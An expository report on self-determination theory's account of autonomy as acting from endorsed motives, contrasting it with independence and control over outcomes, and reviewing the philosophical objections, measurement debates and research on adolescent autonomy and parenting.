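# Autonomy as endorsement in self-determination theory, and how it differs from independence and control over outcomes

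## Self-determination theory and its three needs

Self-determination theory is a theory of motivation and wellbeing. It grew out of experiments on rewards that the psychologist Edward Deci published in the early 1970s. He and Richard Ryan, his colleague at the University of Rochester, later developed it into a general account of motivation. Its central claim is that people thrive to the extent that they can satisfy three psychological needs, for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Deci and Ryan use "autonomy", or "volition", to mean acting from motives that one endorses as one's own. In ordinary speech, autonomy often means doing without help or having power over what happens, but neither reliably shows whether people endorse what they are doing.

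A person can act more autonomously when she lets someone else decide than when she decides alone. Suppose a patient has to choose between surgery and a long course of drugs. She has known her doctor for years, trusts his judgement on this question more than her own, and gladly lets him choose. Now suppose instead that the doctor hands her two leaflets, tells her the decision is hers alone, and leaves the room. She wants advice, feels that she has no way to ask for it, and picks surgery. She is independent only in the second case, where nobody helps her, and she also has more control over which treatment she gets, because she makes the final decision. Yet she acts under pressure, and her choice is less autonomous than when she gladly let the doctor choose.

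In this report, independence means not relying on others for help, support or decisions, and its opposite is reliance. Control over outcomes means the ability to bring about chosen effects. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, or controlled motivation, which means acting under pressure from other people or from one's own guilt and shame. Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, hold that people can rely on others or be independent, and can do either one autonomously or heteronomously.

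A patient who lets a doctor she trusts choose her treatment is not necessarily acting autonomously. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) discuss a person who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority. They argue that the action is not autonomous until the person grasps it as his or her own solution. Similarly, a patient who defers because she believes one does not argue with doctors is acting under subtle pressure. If she has considered who knows more and endorses her decision to delegate, she is relying on the doctor autonomously. The 1987 wording is a little strict for her case, because she might endorse the delegation without understanding much about the treatment. What it takes to endorse a motive is partly a philosophical question.

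### From rewards to needs

The idea that people can act intentionally without feeling that the action is theirs is older than self-determination theory. In his 1958 work on how people explain one another's behaviour, Fritz Heider separated personal causation, in which someone intends an effect, from impersonal causation, in which the surroundings produce the effect regardless of anyone's intentions. Ten years later, Richard de Charms divided personal causation according to whether the person feels like the "origin" of the action or a "pawn" moved by other forces. *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization* (Ryan and Connell, 1989) starts from these distinctions.

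Deci's experiments on intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something because it is interesting in itself, produced a result that de Charms's distinction could help explain. In these studies, participants work on an enjoyable activity such as a puzzle, some for a reward and some without one. The researchers then stop the rewards and observe how much people continue the activity when they are free to do something else. Participants who had been paid tended to lose interest, and in the earliest experiments they ended below their starting level. This conflicted with the view, held by B. F. Skinner and many other psychologists of the time, that all learned behaviour is a product of reinforcement. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) explain that people lose interest because they come to feel that the reward is making them do the activity. In other studies, threats,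 deadlines and surveillance also reduced intrinsic motivation. A choice of puzzles increased it, as did praise for competence, provided that people felt responsible for having done well.

Researchers disagree about how generally rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. In 1996 Eisenberger and Cameron concluded from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that the effect was largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan responded in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 studies, in which tangible rewards that depended on the task did reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci and Ryan call the 1996 analysis "fatally flawed", though they are a party to the dispute. Their own theory also allows for exceptions. In a 1987 review they report that rewards given regardless of the task do the least harm, and that a reward for good work can sometimes maintain or increase interest if it conveys competence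 more than pressure.

Deci and Ryan posited needs for autonomy and competence because intrinsic motivation generally rose when people felt free and capable. They added relatedness partly by accident. In one experiment, children who worked on an interesting activity beside an adult who ignored their attempts to talk showed very little intrinsic motivation. Relatedness became more prominent when the researchers began studying how people take on the values of those around them.

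### What the theory means by a need

In self-determination theory, a need is something that wellbeing requires, whether or not the person wants it. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) begin *Basic psychological need theory* by setting aside everyday uses of the word, such as a child saying they need a toy or an adult saying they need a holiday. Ryan and Deci compare psychological needs to vitamin C. People who don't want vitamin C will still get scurvy if they go without it for long enough. Wanting something strongly is therefore weak evidence that it is a need. Henry Murray's 1938 list of psychological needs included dominance, acquisitiveness and self-abasement, but Deci and Ryan do not count these as needs because plenty of people are healthy without satisfying them.

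Autonomy is the need to experience one's actions as one's own. People whose need for autonomy goes unmet feel pressure and often inner conflict. Competence is the need to feel effective in dealing with one's surroundings. It depends on having chances to use and extend one's skills, and its frustration brings a sense of failure or helplessness. Competence is the closest of the three needs to control over outcomes, but feeling effective is different from being able to produce a given effect. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to others, to be cared for by them and to care for them in return. Vansteenkiste and colleagues also distinguish low satisfaction of a need from its frustration. A person with few friends may have little relatedness, while one whose colleagues actively shut her out experiences frustration, which is worse.

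People can satisfy these needs without aiming at them. In an example from Deci and Ryan, a man plays the keyboard in the evening because the music interests him, not to feel autonomous or competent. He would not enjoy it, though, if someone forced him to play or if the piece were too difficult for him. In the same article, Deci and Ryan interpret an unusually strong desire to control a situation as compensation for earlier thwarting of autonomy or competence, and compare it to an excessive craving for food. This interpretation protects the theory rather conveniently, because any strong desire that is not on the list of needs can be explained as a substitute. Supporting it in a particular case would require independent evidence of the earlier deprivation.

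Deci and Ryan make the very strong claim that the needs are essential, asserting that there are no instances of healthy development, in any culture, in which one of the three was neglected, whether or not the person valued it. Most studies in the field show only that people who report more satisfaction of the needs tend to be better off, which is compatible with some people doing perfectly well with two of the three satisfied. The theory also risks circularity, because Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe the needs as "integral to the very conception of a fully functioning person". To the extent that the needs are part of what full functioning means, only a separate measure of wellbeing can test the theory.

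### One pupil's homework, five kinds of motivation

Most of what people do in a day is not interesting in itself, so a theory of autonomy has to deal with extrinsic motivation, which means doing something for a result separate from the activity. Deci and Ryan distinguish four forms of it and place them in order of increasing autonomy, with intrinsic motivation at the most autonomous end. A girl with mathematics homework can illustrate them all.

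If a student does her mathematics homework because the teacher will shout at her otherwise, her motivation is external regulation, and she will probably stop when the threat does. If nobody checks but she would be ashamed of leaving it undone, her motivation is introjected regulation. She has taken in the rule without accepting it, and now pressures herself. With identified regulation, she does the homework because she wants to understand the subject, however dull she finds the exercises. With integrated regulation, the value she places on mathematics also fits with the rest of what she cares about. For example, she may hope to become an engineer, and the homework doesn't conflict with anything else she wants to be. If she simply enjoys the problems, she is intrinsically motivated. External and introjected regulation count as controlled motivation, and the other three as autonomous. If she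 has no intention of doing the homework, because she thinks she can't do it or sees no point in it, she is in a state called amotivation.

Internalisation is the process by which people make a rule or value taken from others their own, in part or in full, and so move from external towards integrated regulation. Intrinsic motivation is not the last stage of this process. A girl who works for the sake of a career she has wholeheartedly chosen may never enjoy the exercises, but under this theory her work is still fully autonomous.

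Perceived locus of causality, a related term, is whether a person experiences an action as starting from herself or from outside pressure. "Outside" here means outside the self, which is narrower than the person. Ryan and Connell point out that an observer who sees a child working with no adult in sight will naturally locate the cause inside the child, whereas a child who works from shame experiences the shame as pressure. Rebellion does not make an action autonomous either. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) note that a controlled action is usually compliance but can be defiance, and a pupil who refuses homework to spite her father is still reacting to him.

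Ryan and Connell tested the ordering by asking children why they did their schoolwork. In a first survey, 355 pupils in grades 3 to 6 rated how true various reasons were of them. Among four typical reasons for doing homework, those next to each other in the theory's order correlated most strongly (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation). Fear that the teacher would yell correlated at 0.30 with avoiding shame, avoiding shame at 0.34 with wanting to learn, and wanting to learn at 0.41 with finding homework fun. Reasons two steps apart correlated at only 0.12 and 0.09, and the two ends of the scale, yelling and fun, at −0.16. The same order appeared in three further samples with more than 700 children in total. This is less surprising because, after the first survey, Ryan and Connell had dropped eight reasons that varied too little or did not fit the pattern. Their questionnaire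 also had no integrated reasons, so the study did not test that step. They also note that they measured the reasons children give, which may differ from the real causes of what children do.

Children who endorsed either introjected or identified reasons said that they tried hard, and their parents tended to see them as motivated. But endorsing introjected reasons was associated with anxiety about school, and endorsing identified reasons with enjoying it, so two pupils who put in the same effort can feel very differently about school.

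A 1994 experiment by Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone, summarised by Deci and Ryan, gives some idea of how internalisation succeeds or stalls. Participants worked on a boring task, and the experimenters varied whether they gave a meaningful reason for it, whether they acknowledged that it was dull, and whether they spoke in terms of choice or of pressure. The reason, the acknowledgement and the language of choice are typical of what the theory calls autonomy support, which means taking people's perspective seriously and avoiding pressure. Afterwards participants were free to carry on or do something else. When at least two of the three supports had been present, those who carried on longer also tended to value the task and to feel free while doing it. With one support or none, those who carried on longer tended to enjoy the task less and feel less free. Measuring persistence alone would not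 have revealed this difference, which showed only in the participants' own reports.

### Two senses of "control"

The original papers use "control" in two senses. In "controlled motivation", "controlling teacher" or "the control of behavior", it means pressure on a person. In "perceived control" or "locus of control", it means a person's belief about control over outcomes, that is, about whether their actions bring results. Deci and Ryan argue that believing their actions bring results makes people more likely to act intentionally but does not ensure that they act autonomously. The girl with the homework may be certain that studying brings good grades and still study only because her parents insist.

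A finding that uses both senses of "control" can look contradictory. In their 1987 review, Deci and Ryan report that people with a strong "control orientation" tend, moderately, to have an "external locus of control". This means that people who habitually let pressures and rewards steer their behaviour are somewhat more likely to believe that they can't influence events.

### How researchers measure wellbeing

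Studies in this literature often use three kinds of questionnaire. Vitality scales measure how alive and energetic people feel. Depression scales measure symptoms such as low mood and loss of interest, usually over a recent period, and life-satisfaction scales measure how people judge their lives overall. These results can differ, since someone can be free of depressive symptoms but have little energy, or be satisfied with her life as a whole during a miserable month. Many studies also measure pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and Ryan and Deci, in *Brick by Brick*, cite life satisfaction and positive and negative feelings among the outcomes that satisfaction of the needs predicts.

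All of these are self-reports, and autonomy is usually measured by self-report too. When the same person fills in both questionnaires together, a good mood can raise both scores. A single survey also cannot show whether autonomy improves wellbeing or happy people find it easier to endorse what they do. Ryan and Connell's data on motivation suggest how much the choice of informant can matter. In one sample, children's identified reasons for schoolwork correlated at 0.50 with their own answers about curiosity and liking for challenge. In another, identified reasons correlated with adults' ratings of the child's motivation at 0.26 for fathers, 0.17 for mothers and 0.14 for teachers. The questions differed as well as the informants, and teachers see only part of what motivates a child, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. Still, a correlation between one person's answers to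 two questionnaires deserves less weight than one that holds up when someone else does the rating.

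## Autonomy as acting from motives one endorses

In *Self-Regulation and the Problem of Human Autonomy* (2006), Ryan and Deci define autonomy literally, as regulation by the self, and heteronomy as regulation without the self's endorsement. Both definitions depend on what it means to endorse a motive. To explain this, they draw on two groups of philosophers, one interested in what willing something feels like and another in what makes a desire a person's own.

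Alexander Pfänder, an early twentieth-century German phenomenologist, distinguished acts of will from other kinds of striving. A person experiences an act of will as coming from himself, whereas a craving or a fright can feel as if it came from somewhere else. Paul Ricoeur argued in *Freedom and Nature* (1950) that people can will what they did not choose, by consenting to it. Ryan and Deci take from Ricoeur the idea that someone who complies with an outside demand can still act autonomously if he agrees with it.

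Harry Frankfurt explained endorsement in terms of two levels of desire in his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of these should move them to act. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants a different desire to win, and when he takes the drug he feels that something other than his own will has moved him. The willing addict would keep the craving even if he could give it up. Neither man could have resisted, but Frankfurt thinks that only the willing addict acts of his own free will. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), puts more weight on reflection, defining autonomy as the capacity to think critically about one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. In one of his examples, Odysseus has his sailors tie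 him to the mast and ignore whatever he later begs for. Odysseus gives up much of his liberty to protect a preference he endorses.

For Ryan and Deci, endorsement is partly the experience of wholeheartedly supporting what one does and partly something that should survive reflection. A person can feel wholehearted about something she has never thought about, so the experience doesn't guarantee that her endorsement would survive reflection.

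### Stopping for a school bus

A school bus pulls over with its red lights flashing, and the law requires the drivers behind it to stop. One driver notices a police car and stops to avoid a fine. Another stops because he would feel like a terrible person if anyone saw him drive past. A third stops because children are about to cross and she thinks the law is a sensible way to protect them. All three do the same thing, with the same options and the same power over what happens next, and none of them had any say in the law. Only the third driver acts autonomously, because only she endorses her motive for stopping.

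She may be late for work and wish the bus had taken another street. In Frankfurt's terms, she has a desire to drive on and a desire to keep the children safe, and she wants to act on the second.

This verdict rests on the premise that an act is autonomous if the person endorses its motive. Approving of the act isn't enough. The driver who fears the fine approves of stopping, given the police car, just as someone with a gun to his head approves of handing over his wallet. If that counted as endorsement, almost everything people do on purpose would be autonomous. Dworkin suggested in an early paper that people act freely when they do not mind acting for the reasons they have, and the robbery victim does mind acting for his.

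The next premise, which separates autonomy from independence, is that endorsement is compatible with outside influence. The third driver probably learned to care about road safety from her parents and a driving instructor, and the flashing lights prompted her to stop. Dworkin thought that no one could be free of such influences, so a definition of autonomy that excluded them would apply to nobody. Whether she acts autonomously depends on whether the influence gave her a reason she accepts or only made the alternatives worse for her.

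Endorsement comes in degrees. A person can have several motives and endorse only some of them, as when a driver stops partly to protect the children and partly to avoid a fine. They can also endorse a single motive more or less deeply, which is the difference between identified and integrated regulation. The theory includes both kinds of variation, but researchers have found the mixture of motives much easier to measure than the depth of endorsement.

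### Guilt, subordination and manipulation

A law student at the top of her year might have plenty of independence and control over outcomes. Nobody makes her work, she pays her own way, and she nearly always gets the grades she aims for. But she studies because a day off makes her feel worthless. In self-determination theory, she has little autonomy, because her motivation is largely introjected, meaning that guilt and shame drive it. This fits evidence that introjected motivation has mixed effects. In *Putting the pieces together*, Howard, Gagné and Morin (2020) cite meta-analytic findings that link it to taking part in physical education and keeping to a healthy diet, but also to depression and anxiety.

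Her case is harder if she approves of her guilt, saying that it keeps her honest and that she would not want to be without it. In Frankfurt's scheme, this higher-order desire to keep her guilt looks like endorsement. But she may approve of her guilt only because she would feel guilty about letting herself off. Asking whether she endorses her approval raises the same question one level up, with no obvious place to stop. Self-determination theorists avoid this regress by asking whether the motive fits with her other values, needs and interests, which they call integration. If guilt over her work regularly makes her neglect sleep and friends she loves, it is poorly integrated, even if she sincerely defends it.

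In a 1973 essay on servility, Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She wears the clothes he prefers, moves to the city where he finds a better job, and is happy to do so because she believes that serving her family is a woman's proper role. If her parents and teachers punished every sign of ambition in her, and she has never had money of her own, philosophers would call her wishes adaptive preferences. *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster's best-known treatment of the idea, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A person's desires can shrink to fit what is available without her noticing. When the wife lets her husband decide, she may feel as willing as a patient who lets a trusted doctor decide, and a theory based only on present endorsement would have to treat them alike.

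Other people can also produce a preference deliberately. Suppose a lonely man joins a commune whose members shower him with affection, keep him short of sleep and discourage him from calling his family. After a year, he sincerely values obedience to the leader above everything else. He feels no pressure, because he now wants to obey. If autonomy is endorsement, the commune has made his obedience autonomous, which is hard to believe.

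### Objections from history and from social relations

John Christman responds in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by adding a condition about how the desire was formed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process by which she came to have it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be free of self-deception and of influences that disable it. The man in the commune fails this test if he would have resisted had he seen at the start how the lack of sleep and the isolation would change him. Christman does not require that people choose their own upbringing. A woman who learned honesty from strict parents can look back on how she learned it and have no objection.

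The condition works better for cases of manipulation than for cases of oppression. The wife in Hill's example might look back on her childhood and approve of it because she learned the standards she judges it by there. Christman could reply that her upbringing disabled her capacity for reflection. But he would then have to say which upbringings do that, which is difficult to do without appealing to what they teach.

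Some feminist philosophers accept that appeal. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) contains accounts that start from people's place in families, cultures and relationships. On some of these accounts, social relations matter because they build or damage the abilities that autonomy needs, such as imagination and self-trust. Others make social conditions or the content of a person's values part of autonomy itself. In her chapter, Stoljar defends the intuition that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous, and argues that accounts based only on how a person reflects cannot explain it. On her view, the deferential wife lacks autonomy even if her reflection on her life has no obvious fault.

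The drawback is that a philosopher can now overrule a woman's considered view of her own life because it contains values the theory counts as wrong. This would be a particular problem for self-determination theory, which claims that people can autonomously defer to others, follow a tradition or obey a religious rule. If some kinds of deference could never be autonomous, the theorists could no longer judge whether a person defers autonomously by her motives alone. They would need a theory of which norms are oppressive before they could measure autonomy with a questionnaire.

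### The theory's reply

Ryan and Deci's reply is that a person can sincerely endorse a motive without fully endorsing it. A fully autonomous motive has to be integrated with the rest of the person, and she has to be able to reflect on it without defending herself against what she might find. This reply adds neither a test of personal history nor a list of bad values. Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan (2012), in *The index of autonomous functioning*, call this non-defensive reflection "interest-taking", a tendency to reflect openly on what happens in and around oneself, including experiences that might seem threatening. *Mindfulness and Healthy Self-Regulation*, a chapter on awareness in self-determination theory, similarly links autonomy to making sense of one's experience and connecting with one's deeper preferences.

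For Hill's wife, the question is how she responds when she feels a flash of anger at her husband or envies a friend who has gone back to university. If she gets curious about the feeling, thinks it through, and still wants the life she has, the theory gives little reason to call her motives controlled. If she pushes the feeling away because she thinks a good wife would not have it, her contentment depends on not examining it. Much the same applies to the man in the commune, who may be unable to think about his family without panic.

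The reply also involves a prediction. *Acting as One* (Ryan and Deci, 2023) describes a universal human tendency towards growth and integration, which social conditions can support or obstruct. If that is right, values that frustrate people's needs should be hard to integrate, however early they were taught. People who hold such values should show signs of tension, low energy or a need to avoid certain subjects. A psychologist could look for these signs without first deciding which values are oppressive.

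The reply works fairly well for the commune, where old attachments are likely to conflict with the new value, but it is less convincing for the deferential wife in Hill's example. Integration requires a value to fit with the rest of what a person values, and a thorough enough upbringing can make everything fit. If her schooling, religion, friendships and idea of love all encourage deference, she may have nothing that conflicts with it. Open reflection has a similar limit, because a person can examine all her feelings honestly and still not miss a life she never learned to imagine.

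Theorists would need independent evidence to claim that some need of hers is frustrated. If she showed no sign of distress, they would have to accept that her deference is autonomous in their sense, though they might add that her upbringing wronged her in some other way. On this coherent view, autonomy depends on how a person's motives work now, and whether the conditions that produced them were fair is a separate question.

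### Scoring one student's motives

For decades the usual way to put a number on endorsement was the relative autonomy index. Researchers ask people to rate different reasons for doing something, average the ratings for each type of motivation, and combine the averages with fixed weights:

Index = (2 × intrinsic) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

Suppose the law student rates her reasons for studying from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("completely true"). She gives interest in the subject a 2, its importance to her a 4, guilt and shame a 5, and pressure from other people a 3. Her index is 4 + 4 − 5 − 6, or −3, on a scale from −12 to 12. By this measure she is slightly more controlled than autonomous, which seems about right.

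But the score depends heavily on the weights. If guilt and shame had a weight of zero, she would score 2 and count as slightly autonomous. The index also does not show how much motivation a person has. Someone who rates every reason at 5 and someone who rates every reason at 1 both score 0, although the first has many strong reasons to study and the second has hardly any.

In *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation* (2017), Howard, Gagné and Bureau reviewed the index and found no evidence for its weights. The problem is clearest for introjected motivation, which questionnaires measure partly with items about shame and partly with items about pride, such as working hard "because it makes me feel proud of myself". A fixed penalty treats both as equally alien to the person. For the same reason, Howard and colleagues advise against the common practice of averaging introjected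 and external motivation into one "controlled" score. Studies that use such a score may understate the differences between a student who works from pride and one who works from fear.

### The Index of Autonomous Functioning

The relative autonomy index measures motives for a particular activity, but Weinstein and colleagues wanted a short measure of how autonomous people tend to be in general. They wrote 198 statements and gave them to 1,432 people recruited online. They discarded statements that nearly everyone answered the same way, asked five experts to judge the rest, and kept only those that clustered cleanly. Fifteen statements remained, five for each of three facets.

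The first facet is authorship, the sense that one's actions are one's own and match one's values. The original pool included the statement "I genuinely affirm the decisions I make". The second is interest-taking, which covers statements about being interested in one's own feelings and reactions. The third is susceptibility to control, which counts against autonomy and covers pressure from oneself as well as from others. Answers within each facet were consistent (reliabilities of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is the maximum). Weinstein and colleagues recommend using the total score for most purposes.

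However, authorship and interest-taking correlated at only 0.27, so people who feel that they stand behind their actions are only a little more likely than others to examine themselves. This matters for the reply to the philosophers, which relies on open reflection to distinguish full endorsement from mere contentment. Suppose Hill's wife averages 4.6 out of 5 on authorship, 2.0 on interest-taking and 1.6 on susceptibility to control, which becomes 4.4 when reversed. Her total is about 3.7, above the midpoint of 3, so a reader who saw only the total would miss the low interest-taking score that would raise doubts about her endorsement.

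Even that score is self-reported, and someone who avoids threatening feelings may sincerely believe that she is very interested in them. The statistical selection also removed the most direct statement about endorsement, "I feel that I can endorse my decisions", which formed its own cluster, separate from the other authorship statements. One item is weak evidence, but it suggests that respondents may not understand endorsement quite as the theorists do.

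### Do the types of motivation form one continuum?

A single score for autonomy makes most sense if the types of motivation form a continuum, differing mainly in how much autonomy they involve. Ryan and Connell had supported this idea by finding that neighbouring types correlate more strongly than distant ones, and by using an "adjacency index" to summarise how well the correlations matched the predicted order. Chemolli and Gagné (2014) challenged both the method and the conclusion in *Evidence Against the Continuum Structure Underlying Motivation Measures Derived From Self-Determination Theory*. They applied the index to several sets of correlations, some of which clearly fitted the order better than others, and the result supported the continuum every time.

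Chemolli and Gagné then used a stricter test, Rasch analysis, on one questionnaire about work and one about education. Rasch analysis checks whether all the questions measure more or less of a single quantity, as the questions in an arithmetic test might measure arithmetical skill. Because the motivation questions failed this test, the researchers concluded that the types of motivation differ in kind, and argued against using the relative autonomy index.

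The 2017 meta-analysis, which Gagné also co-authored, gave the continuum more support. Howard and colleagues pooled 486 samples with more than 205,000 participants, who had completed one of thirteen questionnaires. The types fell largely into the predicted order in work, education, sport and exercise. When the researchers arranged the types by how closely they correlated, a single line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the pattern. They suggest that Rasch analysis may be too restrictive because it forces every answer onto one dimension.

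The 99 per cent figure describes average correlations among six types of motivation, so it does not mean that one number captures nearly everything about an individual's motives. In a study of 1,547 participants by Sheldon and others, which Howard and colleagues discuss in their 2020 review, a single dimension explained between 38 and 71 per cent of the variation, depending on the sample. The meta-analysis also found large differences between samples in how far apart the types were, and neither age, gender, country nor questionnaire explained them.

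Two of its results bear on what endorsement means. Introjected motivation correlated with identified motivation at 0.60, about as strongly as with external motivation. So people who work from guilt or pride, like the law student, often also believe in what they are doing. Integrated motivation was practically indistinguishable from identified motivation, but the theory needs that distinction to separate a value a person merely accepts from one that fits the rest of her life. The theory's reply to the problem of the deferential wife therefore depends on integrated motivation, the form its questionnaires are worst at detecting.

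Later researchers have mostly tried to measure both the continuum and the separate types of motivation. Howard, Gagné and colleagues did this in *Using Bifactor Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling to Test for a Continuum Structure*, a study of 1,124 Canadian employees. Their statistical model separated what all the answers had in common from what was specific to each type. Intrinsic and identified motivation contributed strongly to the common factor, introjected motivation moderately and external motivation hardly at all, while amotivation counted strongly against it. This is close to the theory's order, though external motivation looks neutral here, whereas the relative autonomy index gives it a large negative weight. An earlier study of 186 university students had found a common factor that seemed to reflect only how motivated they were overall, so the common factor does not always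 measure autonomy.

The 2020 review concludes that the types of motivation differ both in degree and in kind. According to the review, the continuum was never meant to place a person at a single point. A student who has mastered calculus can be expected to know multiplication, but a student who finds law fascinating may or may not also feel guilty when she stops reading. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 344 samples by Howard, Bureau and colleagues, likewise attributes the effects of motivation partly to its degree of autonomy and partly to each type's distinctive features. *On the hierarchical and situational multidimensionality of motivation according to self-determination theory* (2025) compared nine statistical models and favoured a hierarchical one, with an extra factor for the questionnaire items. On this evidence it is reasonable to call one motive more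 autonomous than another, but a single total for a whole person leaves out a lot about their motives.

Self-determination theorists now acknowledge some of these limits. In their 2026 chapter *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, Bradshaw and Ryan treat autonomy both as a need and as a defining feature of the best kinds of motivation, and they separate it from freedom, independence, free will and individualism. They also discuss evidence that groups and whole societies affect individual autonomy, which brings them closer to the relational accounts that treat social conditions as causes. They maintain that a few self-report items often measure autonomy well because it is so prominent in people's experience, but concede that such items "cannot capture the full breadth of the construct". A short questionnaire is likely to detect the law student's guilt, because she notices it every time she takes a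 day off. It is much less likely to detect what puts the deferential wife's autonomy in doubt, because she may never have noticed it herself.

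## Independence and the study of adolescents

Psychologists who study adolescence have often used "autonomy" to mean independence, so that a teenager becomes more autonomous as she relies less on her parents for approval, advice and decisions. Fousiani, Van Petegem and colleagues (2014) contrast this definition with autonomy as endorsement. Combining the two definitions gives four cases, since a teenager may either rely on her parents or act independently, and may or may not endorse doing so.

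Suppose four seventeen-year-olds have to choose their subjects for the last years of school. One girl asks her mother to choose because her mother knows the courses well and the girl trusts her mother's judgement. This is willing reliance. A boy in her class also leaves the choice to his parents, but only because his father stops speaking to him when he disagrees. This is pressured reliance. Another girl has thought hard about what she wants to study, values making the choice herself, and consults no one. This is willing independence. Her friend shows forced independence, since he would have liked some advice but chooses alone because his parents told him he was old enough to sort out his own life.

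A child's independence can lack autonomy even when parents have not pushed the child into it. In *Conceptualizing Parental Autonomy Support* (2007), Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues mention young people who have detached themselves from uncaring parents, and others who act independently to rebel. Van Petegem, Vansteenkiste and Soenens (2014) describe teenagers who break rules mainly to oppose their parents, and cite earlier research in which such teenagers had more emotional and behavioural problems.

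### The detachment debate

The idea that growing up means becoming independent owes much to the psychoanalyst Peter Blos, who in 1967 described adolescence as a second process of individuation. In the first, a small child has to learn that it is a separate person from its mother. According to Blos, an adolescent has to give up an idealised picture of the parents and depend less on their approval for self-esteem and standards of conduct. He expected adolescents who managed this to be better adjusted.

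In 1986 Laurence Steinberg and Susan Silverberg published a questionnaire to measure part of this process, which they called emotional autonomy. It covers seeing one's parents as fallible, seeing them as people with lives outside the family, relying on them less, and feeling that there are sides of oneself they do not know. Teenagers score higher if they deny going to their parents for help before trying to solve a problem themselves, and if they agree that they wish their parents understood who they really are. The item about help is plainly about independence. The item about being understood is odder, because a teenager whose parents took little interest in her would probably agree with it, however much she still needed them.

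Ryan and his colleague John Lynch based a general objection on this in *Emotional autonomy versus detachment* (1989), arguing that the scale measures emotional detachment from parents rather than autonomy or independence. Among 148 young adolescents, those with higher scores reported poorer attachment to their parents but not to their friends, so they were not simply distant from everyone. Among 193 high-school students, those with higher scores reported more rejection by their parents. The students' scores were largely unrelated to whether they thought their parents supported their independence, which is hard to explain if the scale measures a healthy growth of independence.

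In a 1993 article, Steinberg and Susie Lamborn defended the scale, arguing that the meaning of a high score depends on the teenager's relationship with her parents. A teenager who has stopped idealising her parents but can still count on their support is individuating, and only a teenager without that support is detached. If so, high scores should be most beneficial in supportive families. Fuhrman and Holmbeck reported the opposite in *A Contextual-Moderator Analysis of Emotional Autonomy and Adjustment in Adolescence* (1995). High scores were associated with worse adjustment in supportive families and better adjustment in stressful ones. They concluded that high scores do indicate detachment, but that detachment can protect a young person in a bad situation, much as some infants learn to avoid a caregiver who does not comfort them.

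This defends the scale as a measure of something useful, but not as a measure of healthy autonomy. It also complicates the objection, because the daughter of an unpredictable, angry father may be right to keep her distance and may endorse doing so wholeheartedly. Her detachment would then be autonomous in the theory's sense, even though she would have preferred a father she could rely on.

Researchers have disagreed about whether autonomy is good for adolescents partly because they used the same name for different things. In *Autonomy in adolescence* (2024), Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste describe two studies that measured different things under the name "emotional autonomy" in similar samples of Dutch adolescents. In one, the more autonomous adolescents were more depressed and had more physical complaints, while in the other they were less depressed and had higher self-esteem.

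To sort out the names, Van Petegem, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2012) gave several popular autonomy questionnaires to samples of 707 and 783 adolescents. They used factor analysis, which finds scores that tend to rise and fall together. In their analysis, the questionnaires varied along two dimensions, from volition to pressure and from distance to closeness with parents. A measure of detachment and a measure of anxiety about intrusive parents both indicated distance combined with pressure, which supports Ryan and Lynch's suspicion that some measures of "autonomy" pick up something close to its opposite. Making decisions alone was moderately related to both distance and volition. Independence and autonomy are therefore different, though they were somewhat related among these adolescents.

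### What parents encourage

Parents can encourage either independence or autonomy in their children. Soenens and colleagues call the first "promotion of independence" and measured it with statements such as "pushes me to think independently". They call the second "promotion of volitional functioning", another name for autonomy support. A father who insists on a curfew gives his daughter no independence over when she comes home, but he can still support her autonomy by explaining why the curfew matters to him and listening to her objections.

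Soenens and colleagues tested the distinction in three Belgian samples of 396 first-year psychology students (of whom they analysed 390), 495 students of law and education, and 153 secondary-school pupils aged 14 to 16. In all three, a model with separate factors for the two kinds of encouragement fitted the answers much better than a model with a single factor. The two scales were still correlated, at 0.47, 0.39 and 0.32.

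The researchers then combined self-esteem, depressive feelings and social wellbeing into one measure of adjustment. The table gives the correlation of each kind of encouragement with adjustment, followed by a coefficient from a model that includes both kinds. A coefficient of 0.20 means that, among people who report the same amount of the other kind, those who score one standard deviation higher on this kind are on average 0.20 standard deviations better adjusted.

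| Sample | Independence: correlation | Independence: coefficient | Volition: correlation | Volition: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 psychology students | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 495 law and education students | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 153 pupils aged 14 to 16 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

All three coefficients for promotion of volitional functioning were statistically significant, but none of the three for promotion of independence was. The models explained 9 to 16 per cent of the differences in adjustment, so either kind of parenting is only a small part of why some young people do better than others.

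The scale items make the result harder to interpret. Soenens and colleagues dropped the items that belonged to both scales in order to keep the scales apart. Two of the dropped items were about parents who listen to the child's problems and are sensitive to the child's needs, which are central to what the theory means by autonomy support. Four of the six remaining volition items are about letting the child choose, and the most typical was "allows me to decide things for myself". A teenager whose parents let her decide things for herself has a good deal of independence in the ordinary sense, so the study partly compares parents who allow independence with parents who urge it. It supports the advice not to push teenagers towards independence, but it is weaker evidence that having independence makes little difference to them.

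The volition scale also seems to measure an absence of pressure. In the sample of psychology students, it correlated at −0.68 with psychological control, which is parents' use of guilt or withdrawal of affection to make a child comply. The correlation for promotion of independence was only −0.25, and it became slightly positive, at 0.11, once the researchers removed its overlap with the volition scale. Parents who promoted independence without also supporting volition were, if anything, slightly more likely to use psychological control.

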